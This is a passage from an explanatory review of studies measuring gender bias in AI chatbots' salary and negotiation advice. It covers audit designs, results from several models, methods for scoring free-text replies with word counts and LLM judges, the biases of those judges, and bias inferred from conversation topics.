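The blogger then asked o3 to explain its answer in a few bullet points instead of giving only a number. In one bullet, o3 wrote that female physicians earn less than their male colleagues and recommended opening 5–10% above the 75th percentile of local pay to offset this. So information about the pay gap could lead a model to advise women to ask for more. One reply doesn't show how often that happens, but it is a reason to doubt that results from number-only prompts apply to ordinary conversations.

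### Newer models, and what else to ask for

Born and colleagues published the most thorough of the three audits in October 2026. It draws on 86,000 queries in two experiments.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended queries based on what mid-career and senior professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. Each query gave the persona's gender (woman or man), age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, information systems manager or management consultant). The prompts deliberately included little else about the persona, so the models could fill in the rest. The models recommended higher salaries to men in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408, with a margin of error of about $310.

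The second experiment used 80,000 queries, divided equally among Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only a first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended significantly more to men, but the gap for Claude ($15,915) was ten times the gap for Llama ($1,594) on the same prompts.

The average gap across all four models was $5,820, but the researchers advise against relying on this figure because it depends on how much weight each model gets. With equal numbers of queries per model, it is close to the plain average of the four gaps, so Claude accounts for about two-thirds of it. The average gap for the other three models is roughly $2,500, about the same as in the first experiment. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), a feature about the study, says a candidate gets "very different salary advice" depending on gender, which fairly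 describes Claude's answers in this test but exaggerates the difference in Llama's.

The models also gave each candidate a range of salaries to negotiate within, and the men's ranges were wider. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. The researchers interpret the wider ranges as giving men more flexibility. Part of the difference may follow from men's higher targets, since a range of plus or minus 15%, for example, covers more dollars at a higher salary.

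#### Different priorities

Born and colleagues argue that advice on terms such as flexible hours or stock options may matter more than advice on salary. Employers increasingly publish pay ranges and check salaries for gaps, but they often settle these other terms case by case, which makes differences harder to see.

In the first experiment, the researchers extracted about 139,000 mentions of employment terms from the replies and grouped them. Standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave. Men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement, 64% of those of severance pay and 61% of those of stock options. These percentages are shares of each term's mentions, so they don't show what proportion of women or men received that advice, and a term with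 a very lopsided share may have come up only rarely.

The second experiment avoided this problem by having the models rank the same 25 terms for every candidate. In the odds ratios that follow, a value above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a value below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
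|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or equity | 0.61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| | | Salary increases | 0.75 |

The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. The largest differences are more informative than these counts, which may overstate how broad the pattern is. If a model ranks remote work and parental leave higher for women, it has to rank other terms lower for them, and those terms then count as higher priorities for men.

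Wellness programs was the only term without a significant difference. In the open answers of the first experiment, 68% of the mentions of mental health support and wellness programs were in advice to women. A model may therefore mention a subject more often to women without ranking it higher for them.

#### Breadwinners and caregivers

To test their impression that the lists followed traditional gender roles, the researchers asked 500 US adults to rate each of the 25 terms from -10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). The raters did not see the advice.

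The researchers then compared these ratings with how much more the models prioritized each term for men than for women. The two were strongly related, with a Spearman correlation of -0.71 on a scale from -1, when one list's order is the exact reverse of the other's, to 1, when the order is the same. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritize it for men compared with women. With only 25 terms, the estimate is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from -0.86 to -0.45. The relationship appeared in all four models.

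This makes it unlikely that the different priorities were arbitrary. The models favored childcare support for women and equity for men, although the prompts contained nothing about anyone's family or wishes. Born and colleagues name several possible sources of the pattern, including the models' training text and later training on human ratings, but say their method cannot separate them. The correlation also does not show whether the models are only predicting what women and men tend to want, which bears on whether the advice is unfair.

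The findings of both experiments may not generalize widely, because the prompts were in English and concerned American jobs, the judges were all in the United States, and the second experiment used only stereotypically white names. For instance, a model might be less likely to advise anyone to negotiate for parental leave in a country where the law already guarantees a long one.

### Salary figures for other people

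In a larger group of studies, the user is an employer or the model estimates pay from a résumé. These studies test third-person fairness, but they collect similar figures and often control the candidate's details more closely.

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) studied how the amount of information in a prompt affects bias. They put 40 names that Americans associate with Black or white women or men into 42 prompts and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. In some prompts, an employer asks what salary to offer a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. In others, the user asks what to offer the named person for a bicycle, a car or a house, or how likely that person is to win an election or a chess match.

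GPT-4's answers for the bicycle and the house show the effect most clearly. In the first row of the table, the prompt only named the item. In the second it described the item, and in the third it also gave an estimated value.

| Information in the prompt | Bicycle, male seller | Bicycle, female seller | House, male seller | House, female seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item only | $156 | $71 | $372,145 | $327,982 |
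| Description | $345 | $334 | $283,536 | $294,703 |
| Description and estimated value | $395 | $393 | $449,562 | $449,525 |

GPT-4 recommended offering a man more than twice as much as a woman for a bicycle when the prompt included no description. Adding a description nearly closed that gap but reversed the gap for a house. Adding an estimated value almost eliminated the differences. Salinas and colleagues found that a relevant number had this effect in most of their scenarios, while descriptions sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

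In the salary prompts, the number was the candidate's previous salary. Including it may make the model's answers more equal for candidates with the same pay history, but a woman who was underpaid in her last job would get a lower offer as a result. The employer's pay range for the position would be a better number to include.

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) provides further evidence that the information given to a model affects its salary advice. It tested the salaries that models recommended for named candidates in 28 occupations, with and without a short biography. Without a biography, GPT-3.5 recommended significantly different salaries for male and female names in only four occupations, and one or two would be expected by chance. The average gap, regardless of direction, was 1.13% for GPT-3.5 and 3.75% for Llama 3. With a biography, it fell to 0.73% and 1.17%. An earlier paper, *The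 Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), also found a difference between models. ChatGPT gave almost equal salary estimates for women and men, but the first LLaMA did not.

More recent résumé studies still find that models suggest higher pay for men, though the gaps are small. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more willing to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. Across all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have shown these models favoring women.

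*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports an even more consistent pattern. Under one of its instructions to the models, the version of a résumé associated with a man got the higher average salary estimate for every model, group and persona tested. The gaps were small, between 0.98% and 2.82%, but because they all favored men, they do not cancel out.

Models agree less on whether to choose women for higher-paid or lower-paid jobs. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) had models choose between a woman and a man to interview for real job postings, then compared wages in the postings where each model chose the woman with wages in those where it chose the man. The jobs for which the model chose the woman paid about 3% less with Llama 3.1, about 15% more with Llama 3 and 22% more with Ministral. There was no difference with Qwen. These figures concern access to well-paid jobs rather than advice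 on what salary to ask for, so they do not contradict the salary audits. They do suggest that the direction of a model's bias is hard to predict from its maker, since Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both come from Meta.

### Mixed results from India

The strongest evidence against a uniform bias towards men in recent models comes from India. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that nine models gave technology workers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and the Indian model Sarvam 105B. Users in the prompts asked, in English or in Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English common online), what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for freelance work.

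Each of the 39,150 prompts stated one fact about a person's identity, such as caste, religion, disability or gender. That person was the user, except in one of the two versions of the freelance prompts, which gave the customer's identity instead. The prompts also gave a fairly detailed profile. Prompts about a raise, for example, included the employer, the years of experience and a description of the user's performance.

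Across all kinds of identity, answers to prompts that differed only in the stated identity were 20.2% apart on average. For gender alone, the average for English prompts ranged from 8.7% with Gemini 3 Flash to 41.1% with Sarvam 105B. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 1% that Geiger and colleagues found, because Nair and colleagues counted every difference as positive, whichever gender it favored. If a model gave women 10% more in half of the cases and 10% less in the other half, their measure would be 10%, while the difference between the averages for women and men would be close to zero.

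They therefore also measured whether the models kept favoring the same groups. For gender, they ranked five identities (male, female, non-binary, trans woman and trans man) by the figure each one received, and compared the rankings across questions using Kendall's W. This statistic is 1 if the ranking is always the same and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. For English prompts about gender, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest value, 0.217. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B, which had the widest gaps, were among the least consistent, with values too low to distinguish from chance.

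When models did show a preference, they favored different identities. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave men and trans users more than the average across all five identities, and women and non-binary users less. Kimi K2.5 favored non-binary users and gave men less than average.

The rankings also changed when the researchers reworded the question. For each model, they compared the two wordings whose rankings agreed least. In English, the correlation between those rankings averaged only 0.14 for gender, the lowest of the six kinds of identity, and 0.44 for disability. Some of this instability is to be expected, because with only five identities to rank, a small change in the figures can alter the order considerably. Even so, an auditor who used a single wording could easily have named the wrong group as the disadvantaged one.

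### Why the results conflict

The table sets out how the main audits differ.

| Audit | Gender cue | What else the prompt contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Pronouns | Employer, degree, internship | Men about $1,000 higher in the candidate's voice, no significant gap in the manager's |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | "I am a female" | Field, level, city, year | 111 of 400 pairs differed, at most 40 of them by gender |
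| Born and colleagues, open questions | Stated gender | Age, occupation, little else | Men $2,408 higher |
| Born and colleagues, fixed task | First name and pronouns | Same qualifications and experience for all | Men $1,594 to $15,915 higher |
| Nair and colleagues | Stated gender, five identities | Detailed profile | Favored gender differed by model |

The choice of model probably explains a good deal of the disagreement between audits. Born and colleagues gave four models the same prompts and found gaps that differed by a factor of ten. Two audits of different models could therefore disagree even if they used identical methods, and an average over several models depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

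The amount of information in the prompt is another likely reason. In both name audits that varied it, gaps tended to shrink when the prompt included more facts. This could help explain why Geiger and colleagues, who named the employer and described the candidate, found a gap of only 1%. But the Indian prompts were also detailed and still produced unstable answers, so the important factor may be whether the prompt includes a figure close to the answer, such as a pay range or an existing offer. Yet the counter-offer prompts in India stated the offer and still produced the largest gaps for DeepSeek V3.2.

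Results also depend on how gender is signaled and whose voice the question is written in, though the evidence does not point to a simple rule. Geiger and colleagues found a significant gap between "he" and "she" when the question was in the candidate's voice, but not when it was in the manager's. The résumé studies found gaps in favor of men without using the candidate's voice, so such gaps don't depend on it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which drew its users' identities from real conversations, found a gap in the opposite direction. The topic of a real conversation can also confound comparisons between groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job searches, which partly explained why younger users got lower figures.

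Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies report their results. The same answers can look very different when reported as a difference in average dollars, a count of pairs that differ significantly, or an average that ignores direction. Dollar gaps also grow with salaries. The candidate in the ChatGPT audit was a new graduate, while Born and colleagues used managers and consultants aged 35 or 45 in their first experiment, so the same percentage gap would be more dollars in their experiment.

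Two of the audits tested GPT-5.4-mini, which allows a partial check on these explanations. Born and colleagues found that it recommended significantly higher pay to men than to women with American jobs. In the Indian audit, its rankings of five gender identities for English prompts showed little consistency across questions (Kendall's W = 0.10). These results are compatible, since a model can favor men over women on average and still rank the five identities differently from one question to the next. But the audits also differed in country, cue, jobs and statistic. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to run both sets of prompts on the same version of the model and analyze the answers in the same way.

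## How is bias measured when the advice is free text?

An auditor can average salary figures, but most of a chatbot's negotiation advice is prose. Suppose a chatbot advises both a woman and a man to ask for $150,000, then advises her to stress her enthusiasm for the team and him to mention a competing offer. The figures match, but the advice could lead to different results. To compare thousands of such replies, the auditor first has to turn the text into something countable.

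### Counting topics and words

The most direct method is to list topics and record which ones each reply covers, as Born and colleagues did with employment terms. Human coders or a language model following written definitions can do this. The auditor then compares how often each topic appears in replies to women and to men.

Recording mentions is not always enough. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, asked models which factors matter most in choosing a university, once for boys and once for girls. Two versions of ChatGPT put campus safety first for girls and left it out for boys. Llama 3 mentioned safety to both, but listed it second for girls and sixth for boys. An auditor who recorded only mentions would find the difference in ChatGPT's answers and miss the one in Llama's. (Each list is a single answer, so the example only illustrates the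 method.)

Asking models to rank a fixed list, as Born and colleagues did with 25 terms, measures priority directly. Every reply has the same format, so nobody has to interpret it. However, the model can rank only what the auditor included. If the list leaves out competing offers, the audit cannot show whether the model suggests them mainly to men.

Auditors can also classify replies by what they do, such as agreeing with a belief the user has expressed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) did this for conversations with AI companions and found that GPT-4.1 was 19 percentage points more likely to agree with such beliefs when the user was a woman. The study treats this result as exploratory because some of the groups it compared were small. If the pattern also holds for career questions, a woman who writes that she probably doesn't deserve a raise could be more likely than a man to have the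 chatbot agree.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) scores replies on their stance towards the user, how elaborate their vocabulary is and what they contain. Its case study in Chile varied signs of the user's social class, not gender. These signs shifted all three scores, most consistently for questions about employment. Which group got the warmer or more technical replies depended on the model.

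An auditor can compare advice without a list of topics by counting how often each word appears in replies to women and to men, then looking for the words with the largest differences. "Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model", a 2023 study cited by Prabhune and colleagues, found gender differences in both the word choice and style of AI-written reference letters. Word counts are easy to compute and repeat, but they ignore context, so "push for equity" and "don't push for equity yet" each count as one mention of equity.

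### Measuring how varied the answers are

Prabhune and colleagues also tested whether women and men get different amounts of information, a difference they call entropy bias. They collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and MarketWatch, and prepared a male and a female version of each. In one question, a 34-year-old with a new baby describes the family's savings and asks how to buy a house and still retire at 65. The researchers sent the questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

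Their main measure was Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the reply's words that are the word x, and the sum runs over all the different words. Entropy is zero if a reply repeats a single word, and it rises as the reply uses more words more evenly. Because longer replies tend to have higher entropy, the researchers added two measures that depend less on length. For a reply with w words, of which t are different, these are

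CTTR = t / √(2w)

Maas = (log w − log t) / (log w)²

A higher CTTR (corrected type-token ratio) or a lower Maas score means a more varied vocabulary.

None of these three measures accounts for what the words mean. "Ask for $120,000" and "Ask for $150,000" each contain three different words used once, so they get identical scores on every measure. It is also unclear what the researchers calculated. They describe counting words, but their published procedure computes entropy from characters, which reveals even less about a reply's content.

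The measures showed almost no gender gap when averaged over all the questions in a category. The researchers made 48 comparisons (four categories, four models and three measures), and one was significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. But their test was not very sensitive, because it treated replies to the male and female versions as unrelated sets. Differences between questions therefore added noise, which the researchers could have removed by comparing the two versions of each question with each other.

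The researchers then ran each version 50 times and tested each question separately. For GPT-4 Turbo, between 1% and 9% of questions showed a significant gap, depending on the category and measure, which is close to the 5% expected by chance. The share was higher for Llama 3's answers about health (30% to 38%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about jobs (13% to 31%). Some models therefore responded to gender on particular questions, even though the category averages barely differed.

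The researchers read the replies and noticed differences that their formulas could not detect. Answers to women's investment questions gave more attention to security and often suggested consulting a professional. One reply to a single mother implied that she was going through a difficult time, while the reply to a single father did not. The researchers offer these as examples and did not count them, so it is unclear how typical they are. Coding the replies by topic would have shown how often such differences occurred.

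As a remedy, they also proposed generating answers to both versions of a question and having the model merge them. The merged answer had higher entropy than either original in 78% to 90% of cases. But merging two texts almost inevitably increases the variety of words, so the higher entropy is weak evidence that the advice improved.

### How OpenAI compares pairs of answers

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares a tested model's answers. Unlike a word count, its judgment can depend on what the answers mean. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge because they had far more replies than people could read, and because it meant people had to see fewer private chats.

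"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" started with 1.1 million first messages that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written in English. GPT-4o sorted messages into 66 tasks, such as career advice, writing a cover letter and debugging code. These tasks covered only about 30% of all messages, so the researchers also drew a random sample of chats of every kind. For each message, they generated new replies under two female and two male names, giving four female–male pairs to compare. They drew the names from the 15 most common for each gender in US records of births since 1960. The model received each name as ChatGPT normally supplies it, through stored memory or the user's custom instructions.

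For each pair, the judge read the user's message and the two replies, then chose one of three options:

- A: giving reply 1 to a woman and reply 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
- B: giving reply 1 to a man and reply 2 to a woman would be a harmful stereotype.
- C: neither would be.

The researchers hid from the judge which reply had gone to the woman. In early trials where they revealed this, the judge called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they switched the genders and left the texts unchanged, it often called the result harmful again, contradicting its first verdict. With the genders hidden, the judge has to work out which reply a stereotype would give the woman, and the researchers can then check whether the model actually gave her that reply.

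To remove other clues, they replaced the user's name in the replies with a neutral placeholder and dropped the few messages that revealed the user's gender. They also analyzed refusals separately, because the judge tended to flag bias whenever the model had answered one user and refused the other, even if the model refused both genders equally often. Refusals could easily be ten times as common as harmful stereotypes, so the noise from them would have obscured the result.

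GPT-4o also often strongly favored option A or option B regardless of which reply came first. The researchers therefore ran every comparison twice, with the replies swapped the second time. For each verdict, they kept the lower of the two probabilities the judge gave it. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 90%, but after the swap, when the same verdict is B, gives it 30%. The researchers would use 30%, then rescale the probabilities of the three options to add up to 100%. A verdict that depends on the order therefore counts for much less.

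#### Subtracting the reverse stereotypes

Even a perfect judge would find stereotypes in the answers of a model that ignored gender. Consider again the request for "ECE" projects, and suppose that women and men each get education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time. A random pair of replies is then equally likely to be any of these four:

| | Man gets engineering | Man gets education |
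|---|---|---|
| **Woman gets education** | 25% (stereotype) | 25% (no difference) |
| **Woman gets engineering** | 25% (no difference) | 25% (reverse stereotype) |

An auditor who counted only the stereotypes would report a rate of 25%, although the name had no effect. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse stereotypes. For each message x,

h(x) = h_F(x) − h_R(x)

where h_F is the probability that a random pair fits the stereotype and h_R is the probability that it fits the reverse. In this case h is 25% − 25% = 0. The overall score, H, is the average of h over all messages.

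Suppose the name does matter, and women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%. The share of stereotyped pairs is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the share of reversed pairs is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the net score is 20%, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%. This holds for any rates f for women and m for men, because f(1 − m) − (1 − f)m = f − m. If the judge recognizes every such pair, the method gives the same result as counting topics, but the auditor does not have to choose the topics in advance.

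### What OpenAI found

On the random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for all six models tested. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for story writing, where it was over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every newer model stayed below 1% on all tasks. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from stored memory as when it came from custom instructions. Reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction, so most of the pairs the judge flagged were not due to chance.

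These low rates are compatible with the salary gaps that other audits found. The judge was used to detect harmful stereotypes, and it might not flag a pair of replies in which one recommends $140,000 and the other $150,000. A random sample of chats also includes many requests, such as fixing code, to which the person's name has little relevance. Because H is an average, it can be low even if a few kinds of request have large gaps.

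The researchers found no significant gender difference in the quality of replies. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 messages on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale of 1 to 5. The gender gaps were all below 0.1%. However, GPT-4o scored each reply separately, so it could miss differences in the advice itself. For example, two replies can both be clear, complete and polite while one recommends a bolder negotiating strategy than the other.

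To measure the effect of training, the researchers compared four models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards the kinds of replies it prefers. They used 19 tasks, including career advice. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before this stage. Later training can therefore greatly reduce stereotypes of this kind, although the study cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any other fixes OpenAI made at about the same time.

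### Searching for differences nobody has named

Eloundou and colleagues also wanted to find differences that were not stereotypes, or that nobody had thought to look for. Their search has four steps:

1. **Brainstorming.** The judge reads seven messages at a time, each with one reply from "Model A" and one from "Model B", and suggests differences that recur. A actually stands for female names and B for male names, but the instructions do not mention this.
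2. **Consolidation.** The judge rewrites the suggestions as questions, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and removes duplicates.
3. **Labeling.** The judge answers every question for every pair of replies, in both orders.
4. **Selection.** The researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

For GPT-4o mini, the judge picked the reply to the female name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In career advice, it picked the reply to the female name as more personable in 52.1% of pairs and more concise in 51.6%. It picked the reply to the male name as more detailed in 51.7% of pairs and as more likely to have clear headings in 51.7%.

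These differences are too small for any user to notice, and they were statistically significant only because the researchers compared replies to about 20,000 messages per task. People also agreed with the judge much less about features such as simple language than about stereotypes. The researchers therefore present these results as a proof of concept.

### How well judges agree with people

To check the judge, Eloundou and colleagues had people rate pairs of replies to publicly available chats. For each type of rating, they chose about 50 pairs, ranging from no apparent bias to extreme cases, and collected 40 or 50 ratings of each pair. Half of the raters for gender were women and half were men.

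| What the judge rated | Correlation with people's average rating | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| More technical terminology | 0.67 | 76.0% |

OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), emphasizes that the judge and human raters agreed more than 90% of the time on gender. With 52 pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A high correlation also doesn't show that the judge and the raters use the same threshold for bias. If a judge's scores were always double the raters' scores, the correlation would be perfect, but the judge's scores would greatly overstate the bias.

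In the gender cases where the judge and the raters disagreed most, the judge gave higher scores for harmful stereotyping. One user asked for a short biography of someone who loves books, and ChatGPT wrote similar texts that used "her" for Kimberly and "he" for James. On a scale from −1 to 1, the judge scored this pair 0.94 and the raters scored it 0.10. The scores were closer for a joke about expensive desires, at 1.00 from the judge and 0.78 from the raters. In that pair, the reply to Kimberly mentioned a designer handbag and the reply to Robert mentioned a sports car.

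Judges from other companies did about as well on gender if they were capable enough. The correlation with human judgments was 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.26 for the smallest Llama model. A team that uses a small model to save money should therefore check it separately.

Other researchers have validated judges with far fewer raters. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a test of gender bias in generated stories, compared two judge models with two women and two men who labeled 100 stories. The models matched the majority label in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the question. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two of the authors labeled 150 replies. GPT-5.4-mini's labels matched each author's almost as closely as the authors' labels matched each other, which is about as much agreement as one can expect when people disagree.

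Both studies used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The correction matters when bias is rare. If a judge and a person each call 10% of replies stereotyped, they will agree 82% of the time even if they label at random. If they agree 90% of the time, kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ordinary raters may not be the right standard for career advice, since spotting a weak negotiating tactic takes some expertise. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites research in which judges agreed with specialists only about two-thirds of the time on tasks requiring expert knowledge.

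Human raters may share the bias that the auditor wants to measure, so *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) warns that agreement with them does not establish fairness. It also matters which raters an LLM judge agrees with. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that judges given no instructions about demographics tended to agree with white, college-educated raters.

### Biases in the judges themselves

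In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of replies that deserved a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts favoring one kind of reply minus the share favoring the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

Formatting had the largest effect. All five judges favored replies in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over the same content in plain prose, with scores from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The effect of length depended on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B favored longer replies (0.44), GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones.

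Such preferences can distort a gender audit if formatting or length differs by gender. In OpenAI's study, career advice to men was slightly more likely to be detailed and to have clear headings. A judge that rewards headings could rate the men's advice higher even if only its formatting was better. To avoid this, an auditor can strip the formatting before judging and report length as a separate result.

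Soumik found almost no bias towards the first or second reply (0.04 at most), but the test used two identical replies, which makes a tie easy to recognize. Soumik suggests that newer models have largely overcome this bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reversed the order of two candidate replies and found that some judges that handle images as well as text were still sensitive to order. Swapping the order takes only one extra call per pair, so auditors have little reason to skip it. Soumik got the best results by combining a swap with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring guide, but the judge still matched human preferences only 71% of the time.

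The order of the replies may have affected the most striking result of the entropy study. Besides using formulas, Prabhune and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair contained more information. It chose the man's reply more often in 14 of 16 combinations of model and category, and for Llama 3's answers about investments it did so 77% of the time. The researchers hid the genders by labelling the replies "text1" and "text2", but text1 was always the man's. If GPT-4o tended to prefer the first text, the result would look the same as a bias towards men.

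The order of the replies probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the share of verdicts for the man's reply ranged from 44% to 81% although the order never changed. The share was highest for Llama 3's answers about health, which also had the most questions with significant gaps in vocabulary. But nobody can tell how much of the result is due to gender without repeating the test with the order reversed. The result may also partly reflect length, because the instructions told the judge to count a longer text as more informative.

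Language models used as judges can also favor their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this self-preference as a particular threat to the validity of such tests. OpenAI used GPT-4o to judge its own models. Self-preference should not favor either gender within a pair of replies, because the same model wrote both, but it could distort a comparison between companies. A judge may also miss a stereotype that it would have produced itself, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss biases that people would find.

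A judge may have gender stereotypes of its own. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several ways these could affect scores, such as a preference for replies that fit traditional roles or use particular pronouns. These effects are hypotheses and have not been measured. An auditor can test for them with paired prompts, changing only the name or pronouns in a reply and checking whether the judge's score changes.

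OpenAI still used GPT-4o as the judge in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests. The test now consists of more than 600 prompts selected because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. Keeping the same judge makes it easier to compare new models with old ones. But the human ratings that support using GPT-4o come from the 2024 study and cover replies from much older models. To show that GPT-4o is still a reliable judge, OpenAI would have to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings again, using replies from its current models.

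## What happens when the user never states a gender?

Most people who ask a chatbot about pay probably don't mention their gender, but the chatbot can infer it in other ways. The user's first name may be in the account settings. A memory feature may have saved a remark the user made months ago about a husband. Earlier messages in the conversation stay in the prompt and may also reveal the user's gender. Women and men also differ, on average, in the topics they bring up and how they write. When a model infers something about the user from such signals and adapts its answers to it, researchers call this implicit personalization.

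Names are the easiest of these signals to test because an auditor can swap them without changing the rest of the text, as OpenAI did with real chats. Researchers have had to find other designs to test whole conversations, because they can't change the gender of the person who wrote them.

### Real conversations in front of fixed questions

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, by Matthew Kearney, Reuben Binns and Yarin Gal (2025), used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset. In PRISM, 1,396 people talked to 21 language models and reported their own gender, age and ethnicity. Some chose their own topic, while the organizers asked others to discuss their values or a controversial topic.

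The researchers then wrote more than 500 questions about salary, medicine, law, government benefits and politics. The salary questions gave the job title, type of company, location, education and experience, and asked what starting salary to request. Each question was meant to have the same right answer no matter who asked it, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

Next, the researchers placed every conversation before every question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. This produced over four million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For yes-or-no questions, they recorded the probability of each answer. For salaries, they recorded a single figure generated at temperature zero.

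They compared the answers using mixed models that controlled for age, ethnicity and type of conversation, and calculated two scores:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of questions to which women and men got significantly different answers, with a separate regression for each question.
- **Bias** is a consistent shift in one direction across all the questions on a subject, estimated with a single regression.

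A model can have a high sensitivity score and no bias if gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

Both models were highly sensitive to gender and ethnicity, and in some subjects their answers to more than half of the questions changed. These scores are a poor measure of how much the advice changed, because with about 8,000 answers per question even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For medicine and law, the researchers selected the versions of each question that left the model most uncertain, so its answers to ordinary questions might change less.

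The salary bias was small, with the largest average gap a little over $400, or about 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men, the opposite of what most salary audits have found, and Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to non-binary users than to men. The direction of the bias also varied by subject. Llama 3 was more likely to give women answers that favored them in a legal dispute, but both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits.

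Kearney and colleagues attribute these differences to the way people write, but their design cannot isolate writing style. Women and men may have talked about different things, and the regressions did not control for topic. Some users may also have stated their gender. The researchers left such statements in because they wanted to measure bias in real conversations.

### The topic matters more than the user's group

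*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated the test on three other models, using 50 questions per subject and adding 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. After the PRISM conversations, salary gaps between gender groups were only about $100 but statistically significant. The researchers report that users very rarely stated their identity, so such statements probably explain little of the earlier result.

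However, recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation best predicted the recommended salary. For example, models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets. In the second dataset, most conversations began with a preset question that the organizers had assigned at random, so the effect of topic there is unlikely to come from differences between the people who chose each topic.

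The study also compared pairs of PRISM users. The table shows the average difference in Gemma 3's salary recommendations, with groups defined by gender, age, religion and other traits.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic** | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| **Different topic** | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Users from the same group who discussed the same topic got figures about $1,500 apart. That gap grew by over $170 when the topics differed and by at most $14 when the groups differed, so most of the variation came from something in the conversations other than topic or group.

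A gender gap could still arise if women and men bring up different topics. In PRISM, women talked more about travel, cooking and celebrations, and men more about AI, sports and music. A model that responds differently to these topics can give women and men different advice without inferring anyone's gender. Topic seems to be only part of the explanation, because accounting for it reduced the influence of users' demographic traits by only about 14% on average.

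### Writing style

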